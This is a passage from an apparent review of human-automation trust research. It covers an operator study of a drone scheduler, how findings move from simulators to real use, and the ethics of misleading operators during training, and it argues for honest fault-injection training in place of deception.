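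Both results are tentative, but they suggest that some professionals start with less trust than students do. Unfavourable comments meant to correct a student's overtrust could therefore lead a professional to reject useful automation.

### From the simulator to the job

Clare's operators used the scheduler for under an hour, while a professional might use the same software for months. First impressions should matter less over those months, as they did in the Deere & Company study, where the effect of different descriptions faded with experience. Other problems may take longer to appear, and a 20-minute mission cannot show whether an operator stops checking after weeks without a failure.

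In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, 28 people guarded two server rooms against "hackers" with the help of patrolling robots, half on a university campus and half in a virtual copy of it. Trust scores and performance did not differ significantly between the groups, and the paper counts this as support for its hypothesis that trust would be comparable. But with 14 people per group, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.1 standard deviations. To show that trust was similar, the researchers would have to choose the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the true difference is smaller.

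People also scored similarly in the real and virtual versions but worked differently. On the real campus, they mostly stayed in the monitoring room and watched the screens, while in the virtual version they patrolled the buildings more often and found the task more mentally demanding. A designer who tested the monitoring screen in the virtual version might therefore underestimate how much people would rely on the screen in a real building.

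The stakes are also lower than in real operations. Lee and See define trust for situations in which a person is vulnerable, but Clare's operators risked little more than their chance of winning a $100 gift card. Their ratings may be closer to a general opinion of the software than to the trust of someone whose mistakes could kill people. Clare acknowledges that how his results apply when expensive vehicles and lives are at risk is an open question. Higher stakes could make operators check more plans or be more reluctant to overrule the software.

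Some simulator findings should carry over to real robots better than others. An operator can read only one message at a time whether the drones are real or simulated, so a crowded display is likely to cause trouble in both cases. There is much less reason to expect the size of an effect, such as a 10% gain, to be the same outside the simulator.

### Misleading operators on purpose

Clare misled some of his operators by giving them real but one-sided quotations. He also falsely told all of them that the reference line showed the average of earlier users.

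Such methods can be acceptable in research. The Army exempted the study by Wilson and colleagues from some of its rules on human research because the intervention was brief, harmless and unlikely to have lasting adverse effects. Participants had also agreed to take part, and no real target was at risk.

Training for real missions does not meet these conditions. Clare also proposes priming during missions, and says limiting workload could require priming operators to trust the scheduler almost completely, even though the scheduler neglects parts of the map. People on the ground would bear much of the risk without having agreed to it.

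The best argument for misleading operators is that it could prevent accidents if they trusted the automation too much and accurate information did not change their minds. But a trainer would need to know which operators trust the automation too much and how strongly each would react to being misled. Comments that help one person intervene usefully may lead another to watch the wrong part of the screen. False information can also be hard to correct, as Barg-Walkow and Rogers found with people who had been told that an aid was less reliable than it was. Operators who discover that a trainer has lied to them also have good reason to doubt the next warning, even if it is true.

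Trainers can correct overtrust without deceiving anyone. They can tell operators that some practice missions will contain faults, without saying which, and afterwards show them what they missed. Operators would learn to keep checking and would see where the scheduler tends to fail.
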